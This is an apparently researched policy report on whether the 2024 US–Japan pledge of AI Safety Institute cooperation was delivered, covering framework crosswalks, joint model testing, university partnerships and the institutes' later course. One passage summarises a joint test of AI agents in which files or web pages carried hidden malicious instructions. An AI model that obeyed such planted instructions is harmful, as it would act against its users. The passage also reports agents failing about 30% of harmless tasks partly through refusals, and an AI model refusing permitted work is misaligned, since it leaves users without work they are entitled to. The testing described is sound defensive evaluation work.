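# Was the 2024 Biden–Kishida pledge of US–Japan AI Safety Institute cooperation delivered?

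## What the two governments promised in April 2024, and how to check it

During Prime Minister Fumio Kishida's official visit to Washington on 10 April 2024, he and President Joe Biden announced dozens of US–Japan plans for defence, space, energy, health and technology. One was a pledge that their countries' artificial intelligence (AI) safety institutes would work together. These public bodies study how to test AI systems for dangerous or unreliable behaviour, and advise government and industry on what they find. The leaders also welcomed $110 million of new AI research partnerships between American and Japanese universities.

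Both leaders have since left office, and the American institute has had a new name and remit since June 2025. Readers can still check the pledge because such institutes publish documents on much of their work. But the governments worded the pledge loosely, and in two different places, so any check has to start from the texts.

### The two institutes

The US Commerce Department announced the US AI Safety Institute (US AISI) on 1 November 2023, during a summit on AI safety in Britain (*Department of Commerce to Establish U.S. Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute*, 2023). It placed the institute within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), its agency for measurement and technical standards. The institute was to carry out the department's share of the executive order on AI that President Biden had signed that week. This meant developing standards for testing AI models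 and authenticating AI-generated content, and providing test environments where researchers could study new risks. Elizabeth Kelly, who became its first director in February 2024, described its mandate as writing guidelines, evaluating models and doing fundamental research (NIST, *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Key Executive Leadership*). Congress provided $10 million to start the institute, according to the Insights Association's *NIST Launches AI Safety Institute*. The institute could not force companies to hand over models and worked by agreement, as it did with Anthropic and OpenAI (NIST, *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*).

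Kishida announced a Japanese institute in December 2023, and the Japan AI Safety Institute (J-AISI) opened on 14 February 2024. *Launch of AI Safety Institute* (2024), from Japan's Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI), said it would sit within the Information-technology Promotion Agency (IPA), a government agency, and study standards and methods for evaluating AI safety. Ten ministries and agencies and five government-affiliated organisations founded it jointly, according to J-AISI's *National Status Report on AI Safety in Japan 2024* (2025), and a council in the Cabinet Office deliberates on important matters. J-AISI's slides, *Overview of the AI Safety Institute (AISI)* (2024), state that it "is not an R&D organization". It is not a regulator either, and issues no fines or approvals, as JD Supra's *Post Election Japan* notes. Japan's Cabinet Office counted 31 staff, some of them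 on loan from IPA or the research institute RIKEN, and 380 million yen from the supplementary budget for fiscal 2024. J-AISI's *National Status Report on AI Safety in Japan 2025* (2026) gave its size as about 30 people, compared with about 60 at its American counterpart. The report also said J-AISI finds it hard to respond quickly because it is a "virtual organization" with many parent bodies, each with its own rules on information. The Japanese government decided in December 2025 to double the staff.

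When Biden and Kishida met, J-AISI was eight weeks old and the US AISI had had a director for nine weeks. Both governments had already published plans to cooperate. The U.S. Department of Commerce wrote in November 2023 that the US AISI would work with similar institutes in allied and partner nations, and METI listed collaboration with the American and British institutes among J-AISI's main responsibilities the day the institute opened. The April pledge gave these existing plans the backing of both heads of government.

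### Two documents, two wordings

The shorter wording is in the *United States-Japan Joint Leaders' Statement*, published by Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. The Office of the Federal Register filed it among the president's official papers as *Joint Statement by President Biden and Prime Minister Fumio Kishida of Japan* (2024). The statement runs to many pages but covers the institutes in half a sentence. After a commitment to the Hiroshima AI Process, the leaders commit to "strengthening collaboration between the national AI Safety Institutes". The statement doesn't specify what the collaboration should consist of, so a single meeting between officials could satisfy it.

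The details are in a second text published the same day, the White House's *FACT SHEET* (2024). Its opening lines describe it as "bilaterally coordinated", so the wording belongs to both governments. The passage on AI safety has three parts. First, the two countries "plan to support each other in establishing national AI Safety Institutes". Second, they commit to future collaboration, "including on interoperable standards, methods, and evaluations for AI safety". Third, they say that a crosswalk, a document showing which parts of two frameworks correspond, is "currently underway". It was to compare Japan's AI Guidelines for Business, voluntary guidance for companies that develop, provide or use AI, with NIST's AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF), voluntary American guidance on managing AI risks.

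The wording affects what counts as delivery. "Including" means the listed subjects are examples, so joint work on another safety question would also fit. "Interoperable" is a weaker requirement than "common", because each country can keep its own standards and tests as long as people working under one system can understand the other. Read strictly, the sentence on the crosswalk is not a promise. It describes work in progress, but gives no completion date and doesn't name who is doing the work. It is fair to infer a promise to complete the crosswalk, since two governments would be unlikely to advertise a document they meant to abandon.

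The fact sheet has two neighbouring pledges on AI. One is to win more support for the Hiroshima AI Process, through which the G7 countries had agreed principles and a code of conduct for AI in 2023. The other is to reduce the risks of AI-generated content, partly by labelling official government material. Neither pledge gives the two institutes a role, and the list below omits both pledges.

### A political promise

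The White House fact sheet describes its contents as "political understandings" and plans for further cooperation. "Political understandings" has a fairly definite meaning in American practice. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Coordination, Reporting and Publication of International Agreements* (2023), a text counts as an international agreement only if the parties intend it to be legally binding, so a document meant to have only "political or moral weight" does not qualify. Vague undertakings with no objective criteria for judging performance, such as a promise to "help develop a more viable world economic system", do not normally qualify either. A commitment to future collaboration on AI safety is only somewhat more specific than that example.

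The verbs also suggest that the pledge is not legally binding. The State Department's *Guidance on Non-Binding Documents* advises negotiators to avoid "shall", "agree" and "undertake" in such texts and to prefer phrases like "intend to". In the passage on AI safety, the two countries "plan to" support each other and are "committed to" collaborating. Neither government could accuse the other of a legal breach if nothing followed. But the guidance also notes that a non-binding text can carry significant moral or political weight, and governments routinely use such texts for this kind of cooperation. The pledge's lack of legal force is therefore poor evidence that the two sides were not serious.

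The omissions in the passage on AI safety are a better measure of how firmly the two governments meant it. The passage has no deadline, budget or measure of success. The drafters knew how to write commitments that outsiders could check, because other parts of the fact sheet contain them: the two countries were to convene a working group on ship repair by June 2024, Japan was to launch two navigation satellites carrying American payloads by March 2026, and the governments promised to report publicly every year on their progress on floating offshore wind.

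No official body had to track whether the pledge was delivered. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, texts that record the general outcomes of meetings between senior officials and are published within 30 days usually do not go to Congress. The evidence on delivery therefore comes mainly from the institutes' own accounts of their work. J-AISI publishes a yearly status report, which makes the Japanese side easier to follow than the American side.

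The pledge was also weak on the American side because Congress had funded the US AISI but had passed no law to create it. The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, warned in *It's Time for Congress to Support the AI Safety Institute* that a body created by a decision within a department could lose its remit, or be abolished, by another such decision. In June 2025 the US AISI became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), according to July briefing slides from Japan's foreign press centre (FPCJ, 2025). A bill to write the body into law, H.R. 9363, moved forward in the House of Representatives only in 2026, according to FedScoop. Because CAISI is the same body within NIST under a new name, this report counts its work as work by the American party to the pledge.

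### Five items

Taken together, the two documents yield five items that one can look for in the public record.

1. The two countries support each other in setting up their institutes. This appears only in the fact sheet.
2. They cooperate on standards for AI safety, which in practice means the guidance and technical norms that organisations follow.
3. They cooperate on methods and evaluations, that is, on how to test AI models and on the testing itself.
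4. They finish the crosswalk between the AI Guidelines for Business and the AI RMF.
5. The $110 million of university research partnerships comes into being.

Unlike the other items, the university partnerships could have collapsed without either government breaking a promise. The leaders "applaud" them in the joint statement and "welcome" them in the fact sheet. Both texts attribute the money to companies, and the governments promised no funds of their own. The money also had no formal link to the two institutes. The fact sheet lists it under a separate heading on research collaboration, though the joint statement mentions it directly before the sentence on the institutes.

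Mutual support in setting up the institutes is the hardest item to check, because both already existed on the day of the pledge and the governments never explained what support would mean. J-AISI's slides list several early contacts: a panel with the directors of the American and British institutes at Stanford University on 16 April 2024, six days after the Washington meeting; an exchange of views with the United States and others at the Seoul AI summit in May; and another panel with the US AISI's director at the end of that month. Around the same time, the Commerce Department's *U.S. Secretary of Commerce Gina Raimondo Releases Strategic Vision on AI Safety* included Japan's institute among those with which the US AISI had "previously announced collaborations".

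Panels and exchanges of views are weak evidence of support. The most concrete help was with the Japanese translation of the AI RMF, which J-AISI published in July 2024. According to its status report for 2024, J-AISI had gone through the text with the US government, including the Commerce and State Departments, to agree on a shared interpretation. This helped the new institute with one of its first products, although it could equally count as cooperation on standards. J-AISI also published a survey of American AI policy in May 2024, with a summary of what the US AISI does, but that research isn't evidence of US help.

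### How to judge delivery

An item counts as delivered if there is a public record of an output or activity, bodies from both countries took part in it, and it matches the words of the pledge. A guide that J-AISI wrote alone would not count because no American body took part, nor would a joint seminar on quantum computing, because the pledge concerned AI safety.

A delivered item counts as a kept promise even if the work began before 10 April 2024 or stopped afterwards. However, the Washington meeting deserves less credit for work that was already under way, and work that stopped is weaker evidence that the two sides still have a working relationship.

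The answers can differ widely for the crosswalk. There is certainly a public output, since NIST's list of *Crosswalk Documents* has two comparisons with the Japanese guidelines, one of terminology dated 29 April 2024 and one of concepts dated 17 September. J-AISI dates each a day later, probably because of the time difference. The titles on the list name both J-AISI and NIST, though NIST gives J-AISI as the provider. Both documents cover exactly the subject given in the fact sheet, although the governments had mentioned only one crosswalk.

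The timing looks less impressive. The first comparison appeared 19 days after the pledge, but according to J-AISI, work on the crosswalk had been under way since January 2024, before the institute itself existed. When the two leaders announced a comparison with the AI Guidelines for Business, the Japanese government had not yet published the guidelines, which came out on 19 April.

Japan has revised the guidelines several times since, most recently with version 1.2 in March 2026, while NIST's list shows no comparison with them later than September 2024. The two governments clearly delivered the crosswalk they promised. But officials had started it three months before Biden and Kishida met, and would very probably have finished it even if the two leaders had never mentioned it.

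## The published comparisons of guidance and the joint testing of AI models

Cooperation on standards is clearly documented in two crosswalks and a translation, all published in 2024. Joint testing of AI models is harder to attribute to the pledge because it took place in a ten-member group, and the American and Japanese institutes worked on different rounds of it.

### How the crosswalks work

To make a crosswalk, the compilers take each concept in one framework, look for matching passages in the other, record where to find them and note differences in meaning. J-AISI's *AISIの取り組み状況と今後の取り組み予定* (2024), a set of slides on its work and plans, explains that a crosswalk helps organisations set priorities and makes compliance easier.

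The compilers started from the AI RMF both times. According to the slides, they compared definitions between February and April 2024, then spent May to August checking how the two documents use the terms in context, since terms with similar definitions can be used differently. The slides put the start of the work a month later than J-AISI's status report does.

NIST's *Crosswalk 1* covers terminology. One column has the seven characteristics of trustworthy AI in the AI RMF, such as safety and fairness, and the other has the closest definitions in Japan's AI Guidelines for Business. The row on security and resilience, in paraphrase, looks like this:

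| | AI RMF | AI Guidelines for Business |
|---|---|---|
| Security | Protection against unauthorised access and use keeps the system confidential, intact and available | Companies maintain the same three properties and ensure safe use, through measures that are reasonable for current technology. They recognise that they cannot remove every vulnerability |
| Resilience | The system withstands unexpected events or changes, or keeps working and degrades safely when necessary | No clear mention |
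| Related Japanese principle | | Ensuring security, including attention to the latest trends |

A company that meets the American description of security also meets most of the Japanese one. But a company that follows only the Japanese guidelines may never have planned how its system should behave when something goes wrong, which is part of trustworthiness under the AI RMF.

The Japanese guidelines also discuss validation, explainability, interpretability and privacy without defining them. NIST sorts bias into three categories, while the Japanese text assumes that many kinds exist but does not classify them. The AI RMF, in turn, does not define four of the Japanese principles: human-centricity, education and literacy, fair competition, and innovation. The last two concern the economy more than the behaviour of any AI system. Japan asks companies to help keep markets competitive and to promote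 innovation across society.

NIST's *Crosswalk 2* covers concepts and is more useful for everyday work. It has 39 topics from the Playbook, NIST's companion to the AI RMF. Each row gives the relevant parts of the AI RMF, the matching sections of the Japanese guidelines and a note on similarities and differences. *AI Safety Institute publishes NIST AI RMF and AI Guidelines for Business*, from the trade source DataGuidance, dates Crosswalk 2 to 27 September 2024. This looks like a mistake, since NIST and J-AISI both date it more than a week earlier.

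For example, a company that operates in both countries and is about to retire an AI system can use the row on decommissioning, which lists two provisions of the AI RMF and two passages in a Japanese appendix for business users. The AI RMF emphasizes mechanisms and responsibilities for shutting the system down safely, while the Japanese guidelines focus on what the company should disclose to stakeholders after the service ends. The company can therefore keep its American procedure and add a disclosure step without searching both frameworks in full.

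Five other rows describe a difference. On adversarial attacks, for example, the AI RMF also recommends red teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses. On deployment, the Japanese guidelines add incentives for reporting problems. The other 33 rows are marked "No differences noted", which a footnote defines as no major conceptual difference, so smaller differences may remain.

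J-AISI's slides name eight terms on which the frameworks differ in emphasis, including three that the published crosswalk marks as showing no difference: continual improvement, continuous monitoring and risk culture. According to the slides, the AI RMF focuses on continually improving the AI system, while the Japanese guidelines also cover the company's system for managing AI. A company that relied on the crosswalk alone would miss this. The crosswalk also has no row for Japanese principles without an American counterpart, such as fair competition, because all its topics come from the American Playbook.

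The documents also contain evidence that both countries took part. Crosswalk 2 states that Japan identified the matching sections of its own guidelines, wording that makes sense only if somebody else was also working on the document. J-AISI's slides quote a NIST official responsible for crosswalks, who found the examples of differing emphasis persuasive and very useful for organisations that build or use AI. A place on NIST's list of crosswalks would be weak evidence of American involvement, because NIST lists crosswalks that outside users submit, after its staff have checked them.

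The comparisons save companies time and reduce duplicated procedures. J-AISI's *AISIの今年度の取り組み状況と今後の取り組み予定* (2025) adds that the AI RMF can act as a bridge to other countries' guidance, because NIST's list also links it to Singapore's AI Verify framework and several international standards.

However, a crosswalk doesn't entitle a company that follows the AI RMF to any certificate or approval in Japan, or vice versa. NIST warns that listing a crosswalk doesn't mean it endorses the other framework, or that either document fully covers the other. A crosswalk also doesn't test AI models, so a company could complete every matching procedure and still release a model that behaves dangerously.

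### The translation, and what happened after 2024

NIST published J-AISI's July 2024 Japanese translation of the AI RMF in its own publication series as *AI Risk Management Framework* (2024), with NIST's Elham Tabassi listed as the author. This makes the translation an official US text as well. The translation also makes the crosswalks more useful in Japan, since staff can read the parts of the AI RMF that the crosswalks cite in Japanese.

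Neither crosswalk has kept up with revisions to the Japanese guidelines, although J-AISI said one use of the crosswalks was to help both countries revise their documents. Version 1.1 of the guidelines, from March 2025, added new risks and reflected recent changes in technology and governance. The crosswalks still refer to sections of the first edition, so readers of the current guidelines have to check that each reference leads to the right passage.

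Other organisations on the same list have continued to update their crosswalks. The American standards committee INCITS/AI issued a revised crosswalk to an international standard on AI risk in August 2025. Singapore, which had a crosswalk to the AI RMF from 2023, added one to NIST's newer generative AI profile in May 2025. The list includes no Japanese equivalent, and the two Japanese crosswalks cover only version 1.0 of the AI RMF.

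J-AISI's *AI セーフティ年次レポート 2025* (2026), the Japanese text of its latest status report, proposes a standard procedure for making crosswalks, covering evaluation datasets and other resources as well as guidance. J-AISI planned to publish a discussion paper in March 2026. A standard procedure could reduce the work of updating crosswalks, but J-AISI presents the idea as its own and names no American partner.

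### Three rounds of joint testing

The pledge also covered methods and evaluations. The main forum for this work has been the International Network, which first met in San Francisco on 20 and 21 November 2024. Its ten members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. According to J-AISI's slides, the United States became chair for the first year, and Singapore and Japan took charge of the joint testing track.

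The Network has published three joint testing exercises. The lists of participants put the American and Japanese institutes in different ones.

| Exercise | First results | US body | J-AISI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot on one open model | November 2024 | Ran tests | Not named as a tester |
| Model safeguards in different languages | February 2025 | Not listed | Took part, as one of the leaders |
| AI agents | July 2025 | Not listed | Took part |

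The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* describes the pilot. The American, British and Singaporean institutes ran it to find out what happens when several institutes test the same model. They tested Llama 3.1 405B, an open model, on school mathematics problems, reading comprehension and tasks in 14 languages. The Network acknowledged that the mathematics and reading tests were probably too easy to separate good models from better ones.

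The three teams' results differed at first. On the mathematics problems, Singapore's initial score was 89.9%, against 94.8% for the UK and 96.4% for the United States. The teams shared their code and logs and traced the gap to differences in how their software picked the answer out of the model's text and how much text the model could produce while reasoning. Singapore's corrected score was 96.2%.

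On reading comprehension, the gap came from the testers' deliberate choices. The American team refined its instructions and had the model reason step by step, and got 82.7 on a scale that combines precision and completeness. Singapore and the UK used basic instructions and got 77.5 and 73.3. The same model's score therefore varied by almost ten points depending on which government tested it. This is a good practical reason for the "interoperable" methods in the fact sheet, because a Japanese official reading an American score needs to know how the testers obtained it.

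Japan's part in the pilot is unclear. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes credits "input from other Network Members" and mentions discussions of the results across the whole group. J-AISI may well have contributed to both, but the Network names only three institutes as testers, and J-AISI is not one of them.

The pilot also suggested that native speakers could make tests in other languages fairer, and the second exercise put this into practice. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026) covers Cantonese, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin Chinese and Telugu. It examines how well models' safeguards work, how good their refusals are, and how reliably another AI model can grade the answers. Singapore, Japan and the UK led the work, according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Improving international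 testing of foundation AI models* (2025). Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Kenya and South Korea also took part. The United States is the only member of the Network not listed.

The same nine members carried out the third exercise, on AI agents, systems that use software tools to complete tasks. The UK led a strand on cybersecurity, and Singapore led the other, on fraud and leaks of sensitive information. The European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025) reports that the EU's AI Office was among the testers in the cybersecurity strand.

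Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains*, describe Singapore's strand in detail. The participants translated 156 English tasks into eight other languages, including Japanese. Some tasks were openly harmful requests, such as finding a fake passport. In others, the user's request was harmless but a file or web page contained a hidden malicious instruction. A third group involved vague or risky requests, such as sending information to someone who shares a name with other contacts. The tools were simulated, so the agents could do no real damage. Two AI models and human annotators graded each agent's actions.

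The larger agent passed about 46% of the tasks on average across the languages, and the smaller one about 23%. In the second exercise, which used ordinary conversations, the best results had reached about 99%. Seah and colleagues take this as a sign that agents are harder to make safe, but they caution that the two exercises used different models and tasks.

The low pass rates do not measure danger alone, because an agent also failed if it refused a harmless task and, in some cases, if it could not operate the tools. In English, agents failed to carry out about 30% of the harmless tasks. Each result also comes from a single run, and translation errors affected some tools. For testing institutes, the figures for the AI graders are probably more useful. One grader disagreed with the human annotators in 15% to 36% of cases, depending on the language, and the other in 23% to 41%. Both usually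 erred by being too lenient.

J-AISI checked Singapore's grading of the English results in this exercise, together with Australia and South Korea, and its director, Akiko Murakami, is listed as a contributor. The pledge covered this kind of work on methods and evaluations, but there is no record that the American institute took part.

None of the reports explains the American absence. The change to the US AISI's name and remit is unlikely to be the reason, since the Network had published the first results of the second exercise in February 2025, four months earlier. The US AISI was already less visible that February. It joined the Network's Paris meeting online, according to J-AISI's slides, while the State Department and the White House took part. The members intended to keep the Network going and agreed to concentrate on technical matters.

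### The Network under a new name

The Network met again in Vancouver in July 2025 and in San Diego that December. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* announced that in San Diego the Network had become the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with the UK as coordinator. Hersey and Yoo (2025) reported in *Global AI safety network latest to drop 'safety' from name* that the new name reflected a change in the group's priorities. J-AISI presented its own software for evaluating AI safety at the San Diego meeting.

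In February 2026 the members met in India and published a paper on points of consensus and open questions in AI evaluation. According to J-AISI's status report, they agreed that an evaluation needs a clear purpose. The open questions included how to measure and evaluate AI in light of how it is really used. These modest points matter because the pilot had shown how easily institutes can produce different scores when they don't settle the basics first. At a later meeting in Seoul, the Network produced a best practice document, which UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* introduces.

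The United States was still a member of the Network in 2026 but no longer chaired it. UK AISI, Britain's AI Security Institute, listed it among the ten members in February, and J-AISI's *Japan AI Safety Institute (J-AISI)* (2026) did the same in July. J-AISI's status report mentions no joint testing exercise after the third.

### Whether ten members can keep a promise between two

There is a reasonable case for counting the Network's work toward the pledge. Neither the joint statement nor the fact sheet requires the two institutes to work alone, and tests that only two countries accept would be of limited use to companies that sell worldwide. At the start, the American institute chaired the Network and the Japanese institute jointly led its testing track. Both countries also belong to the group that published the February 2026 paper on evaluation methods.

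But shared membership is weak evidence that the pledge was delivered. Kenya and Canada had made no such pledge to each other, yet they could cite the same paper as evidence of a special partnership. The paper is a joint statement of ten members' views, and it doesn't show how much the American or Japanese side contributed. It can fairly be counted as limited cooperation on methods.

The reports on the joint testing exercises name the participants. The American body ran tests in the first exercise and J-AISI took part in the second and third, but no published report lists both as testers in the same exercise. J-AISI's involvement in the pilot's discussions is too vague to count as evidence of joint testing. The crosswalks and the translation are therefore much better evidence of work between the two countries than anything the Network has published. In March 2026, J-AISI noted that some Network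 members were exploring technical cooperation in pairs, but it did not say which ones.

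## The $110 million university research partnerships

Both university partnerships were still active in 2026, but the funders have publicly accounted for at most $75.5 million of the $110 million. Only a small part of the research concerns AI safety.

The partners signed their agreements at the Commerce Department in Washington on 9 April 2024, the day before Biden and Kishida met. One partnership is between the University of Washington in Seattle and the University of Tsukuba, north-east of Tokyo. The other is between Carnegie Mellon University (CMU) in Pittsburgh and Keio University in Tokyo. The agreements followed similar US–Japanese partnerships on quantum computing and semiconductors in 2023, for which IBM, Google and Micron provided $210 million, according to U.S. Embassy Tokyo's *The United States and Japan Announce Two New University-Corporate AI Partnerships* (2024).

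Neither safety institute is among the partnerships' members or funders, though Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo, whose department housed the US AISI, helped announce them and said the United States wanted to lead on "safe and responsible" AI.

### Who pays, and for how long

| Funder | Sum made public | Partnership | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $25 million | Washington–Tsukuba | Ten years |
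| NVIDIA | $25 million | Washington–Tsukuba | Ten years |
| Arm and SoftBank Group | $15.5 million, to CMU | CMU–Keio | Not stated |
| Microsoft | $10 million, possibly shared with the University of Tokyo | CMU–Keio | Five years |
| Nine Japanese companies | None | CMU–Keio | Not stated |

Amazon promised $25 million over ten years for the universities of Washington and Tsukuba, and NVIDIA committed the same amount, according to Berry in *NVIDIA Joins $110 Million Partnership to Help Universities Teach AI Skills*. GeekWire reported that the two universities were to split the $50 million.

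That leaves $60 million of the total for CMU and Keio, and much of it is hard to trace. The chip designer Arm announced that it and its majority owner, SoftBank Group, would give CMU $15.5 million (Arm, 2025). Microsoft promised $10 million in "resource grants" over five years to "both" the University of Tokyo and the CMU–Keio partnership (Microsoft, 2024). This could mean $10 million each or $10 million between them, and some of it may be computing services instead of cash.

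The nine Japanese companies are research members of a new AI centre at Keio. Keio University's *慶應義塾大学がカーネギーメロン大学と産業界と連携、次世代の AI をリードする研究センターを設立* (2024) lists them as Itochu Techno-Solutions, Mitsubishi UFJ Financial Group, Sony Research, Toyota Systems, KDDI, NEC, SoftBank Corp., Tokio Marine and TOPPAN, but gives no funding amounts. Even if the partnership gets a full $10 million from Microsoft, the announcements don't account for $34.5 million. The nine companies may be providing all of it, or Arm and SoftBank Group may have pledged more than they announced for CMU.

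The two partnerships also differ in length. The Keio centre's operating period ends in March 2029, according to Keio University's *Keio AI Research Center* (2026). The Washington–Tsukuba partnership is due to finish about five years later.

### What Washington and Tsukuba have done

The April 2024 ceremony produced only a letter of intent. Two weeks later, the University of Tsukuba's *AI パートナーシップ（筑波大学と UW、NVIDIA、Amazon）秋以降の発進に向けて* (2024) said that the partners still had to negotiate formal contracts and hoped to start joint research in the autumn at the earliest. The partnership, named the Cross-Pacific AI Initiative (X-PAI), officially launched on 23 April 2025, a year after the signing. At the launch, the Tsukuba co-director described an AI education and research hub due for completion in 2026, according to X-PAI (2025).

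Amazon had said its money would support four programmes every year: research grants, fellowships for doctoral and postdoctoral researchers, a ten-week summer research programme for undergraduates, and a three-week entrepreneurship bootcamp. The research grants are the best documented. Researchers submitted outlines in November 2024 and full proposals in March 2025. X-PAI's *Call for proposals* offered $125,000 to $400,000 a year for two years. Committees with members from both universities would recommend the best proposals, and the companies would choose which to fund and whether to give money or computing time. The decisions came late because of what X-PAI called an "unexpected administrative delay" at the companies.

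X-PAI's *2025 Funded Projects* lists eight winning projects. Five have researchers from both universities, two are entirely at Washington and one is entirely at Tsukuba. The list doesn't give award sizes, but if each project received one award in the advertised range, the eight would together get roughly $1 million to $3.2 million a year. Spread evenly over ten years, the $50 million would come to $5 million a year.

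This estimate may be too low for the joint projects. The University of Tsukuba's own version of the call, *日米AIパートナーシップ研究公募*, barred applicants from passing any of their budget to colleagues in Seattle, so some joint projects may have received an award on each side. The fellowships and other programmes could also account for part of the gap.

There is less evidence that those other programmes have started. X-PAI's *News*, a list kept by Tsukuba, covers seminars, visits and training in Amazon's cloud services between August 2024 and April 2026. It doesn't mention a fellowship, summer programme or bootcamp, but this is weak evidence that none has started, because it doesn't announce the research grants either, and those do exist. The list also shows that at least one joint project has led to direct contact between the universities. Two Washington members of a project on sleep disorders gave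 seminars at Tsukuba's sleep institute in January and April 2026.

### What CMU and Keio have done

CMU and Keio started sooner. Keio opened its AI centre in September 2024, five months after the signing, and the universities held their first joint event in Pittsburgh that November. About 100 people attended a second event at Keio in April 2025, where students and companies presented 20 posters, according to Keio University's *Event Report on the Keio-CMU AI Research Workshop 2025* (2025). Keio's president visited CMU with professors and company representatives in September 2025. By then, Keio students were already studying at CMU, according to Keio University's *Report on Visit to Carnegie Mellon University to Deepen Partnership* (2025).

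Joint research had also begun. Arm described a project in which researchers from both universities were developing robots that better understand their own abilities, so they can complete more household tasks.

The most specific evidence that the money is being spent is a fellowship programme for doctoral students. *Eight Carnegie Mellon Students Named SoftBank Group–Arm Fellows* (Kohlhaas, 2025) introduces the first eight fellows. SoftBank Group pays their tuition, fees and research expenses, plus a stipend, for one or two years. All eight are CMU students, though, and Kohlhaas names no Keio collaborators. The fellowships show that the companies are paying for research, but they are weak evidence of cooperation between the two countries.

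The announcements for both partnerships include pledges and the range of possible awards, but no totals for money received or spent. They describe posters, seminars and visits, but no published papers. Papers may well exist, since Amazon and NVIDIA planned to give X-PAI researchers a standard statement acknowledging the companies' support. Searching for that statement would be one way to count any papers.

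### How much of the research concerns safety

X-PAI invited proposals in five fields: robotics, health and ageing, climate and sustainability, more efficient AI models, and trustworthy AI. The last field made safety research eligible for funding from the start. Tetsuya Sakurai, who leads the partnership at Tsukuba, had said in April 2024 that it was important to speed up research on AI that people can trust and that protects privacy.

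Few of the winning projects are about safety. Three concern health care: detecting pneumonia in older people, diagnosing and treating sleep disorders, and supporting nurses. Two concern robots, one of them for ageing societies. Another is about managing supply chains for perishable goods, and one is about using technology to change how people interact.

The remaining project is "Inferring Strategic Behavior to Ensure Trustworthy Multi-agent AI Systems". A multi-agent system is one in which several AI programs cooperate or compete. Judging by the title, the researchers aim to infer such programs' goals from their behaviour. This could be useful to a safety institute, because a program's behaviour may not match its stated goal. This project is the closest of them to AI safety, but all five researchers are at the University of Washington, so it has no Japanese participant.

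CMU and Keio did not make safety one of their research areas. Carnegie Mellon University (2024) listed five: models that handle several languages and types of data, robots and other AI with a physical body, autonomous AI that coexists with people, life sciences, and scientific discovery. Keio University's *Keio AI Research Center* lists 17 Keio academics, who specialise in subjects such as computer vision, robotics, speech and chemistry. None lists AI safety as a field.

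Some of this work counts as safety research on a broad definition. CMU and Keio planned research on reducing hallucinations (false statements presented as fact) in AI models that analyse images. A robot that can detect when a task is beyond its abilities is also less likely to cause an accident. But this research is meant to make particular systems more reliable, whereas the governments' pledge was about standards and tests that both countries could use.

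Other work may give safety institutes more to test. One of the CMU fellows, Pranjal Aggarwal, is developing agents that operate computers on their own and improve themselves. The third joint testing exercise covered such agents.

Of the eight X-PAI projects and eight CMU fellowships, one is mainly about the trustworthiness of AI. Its share of the money could be higher or lower than one-sixteenth, because neither partnership has published individual award sums.

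### Argonne, RIKEN and the Genesis Mission

The White House also listed two government research agreements in the same paragraph of the fact sheet as the university partnerships. Argonne National Laboratory, which belongs to the US Department of Energy, had signed a memorandum on AI for science with RIKEN, a government-backed Japanese research institute. The department also had a new arrangement with Japan's science ministry, MEXT, on high-performance computing and AI. Both agreements concerned the use of AI and computing power in research.

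A much larger scheme followed in June 2026, when Japan became the first international partner in the Genesis Mission, a US programme that applies AI to science. Each country plans to invest $500 million over five years, according to the U.S. Department of Energy's *United States and Japan Announce Historic $1 Billion Partnership*. Eleven joint teams will draw on twelve of the department's laboratories and twelve Japanese institutions. They will work on quantum information, fusion energy, biotechnology, advanced materials, particle physics and autonomous laboratories, with access to the department's supercomputers and to Japan's Fugaku supercomputer.

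RIKEN is involved in two of the early plans. One is to build laboratories where AI and robots run experiments, with the University of Tokyo, Japan's National Institute for Materials Science and American laboratories as partners. The other is to improve particle accelerators.

The Department of Energy traces this partnership to a January 2026 statement of intent and the 2025 Technology Prosperity Deal. The department, RIKEN and MEXT were also involved in the 2024 memorandum, and Argonne may be one of the partnership's twelve American laboratories. The memorandum may have helped American and Japanese scientists work together, but there is no documented link between it and the $1 billion.

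AI safety is not among the partnership's listed fields either. The work on autonomous laboratories comes closest to it, since an AI system that controls equipment and materials could do physical damage. The teams may have to study that risk to run the laboratories, but the department presents the work as a way to speed up scientific discovery.

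## The two institutes after the US one became CAISI

Research cooperation between the two governments grew in 2026, but there is little sign of joint work by the two safety institutes. In October 2025, four months after the US AISI became CAISI, the governments promised to continue the institutes' partnership with a new purpose. J-AISI lists nothing produced jointly with CAISI in its accounts of its work since then.

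### From safety institute to standards centre

Donald Trump returned to the presidency in January 2025. That June, his Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, re-established the US AISI as CAISI, according to a note NIST later added to *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*. Lutnick also made CAISI the industry's main contact in the US government for joint research, best practices and testing commercial AI systems, as NIST explained in *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* (2026).

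CAISI kept testing AI models, and by May 2026 it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on models that had not yet been released. In November 2024 the US AISI had set up a taskforce called TRAINS to study AI's risks to national security, in areas such as cybersecurity and nuclear, chemical and biological security. The taskforce began with the Departments of Defense, Energy and Homeland Security and the National Institutes of Health, and by May 2026 it had participants from more than ten agencies.

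The American interest in national security therefore predates the new name, but it does leave less common ground with Japan. In its status report for 2025, J-AISI defines AI safety to include fairness, privacy and transparency as well as security, and says that the American work has expanded into national security.

The new administration also preferred bilateral agreements to global arrangements, as McKenzie (2025) reported in *US Signs Tech Deals with Japan and South Korea*. "We reject global governance of AI innovation," said Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, during a visit to Japan in October 2025. This policy was bad for the International Network but not necessarily for a partnership between two institutes.

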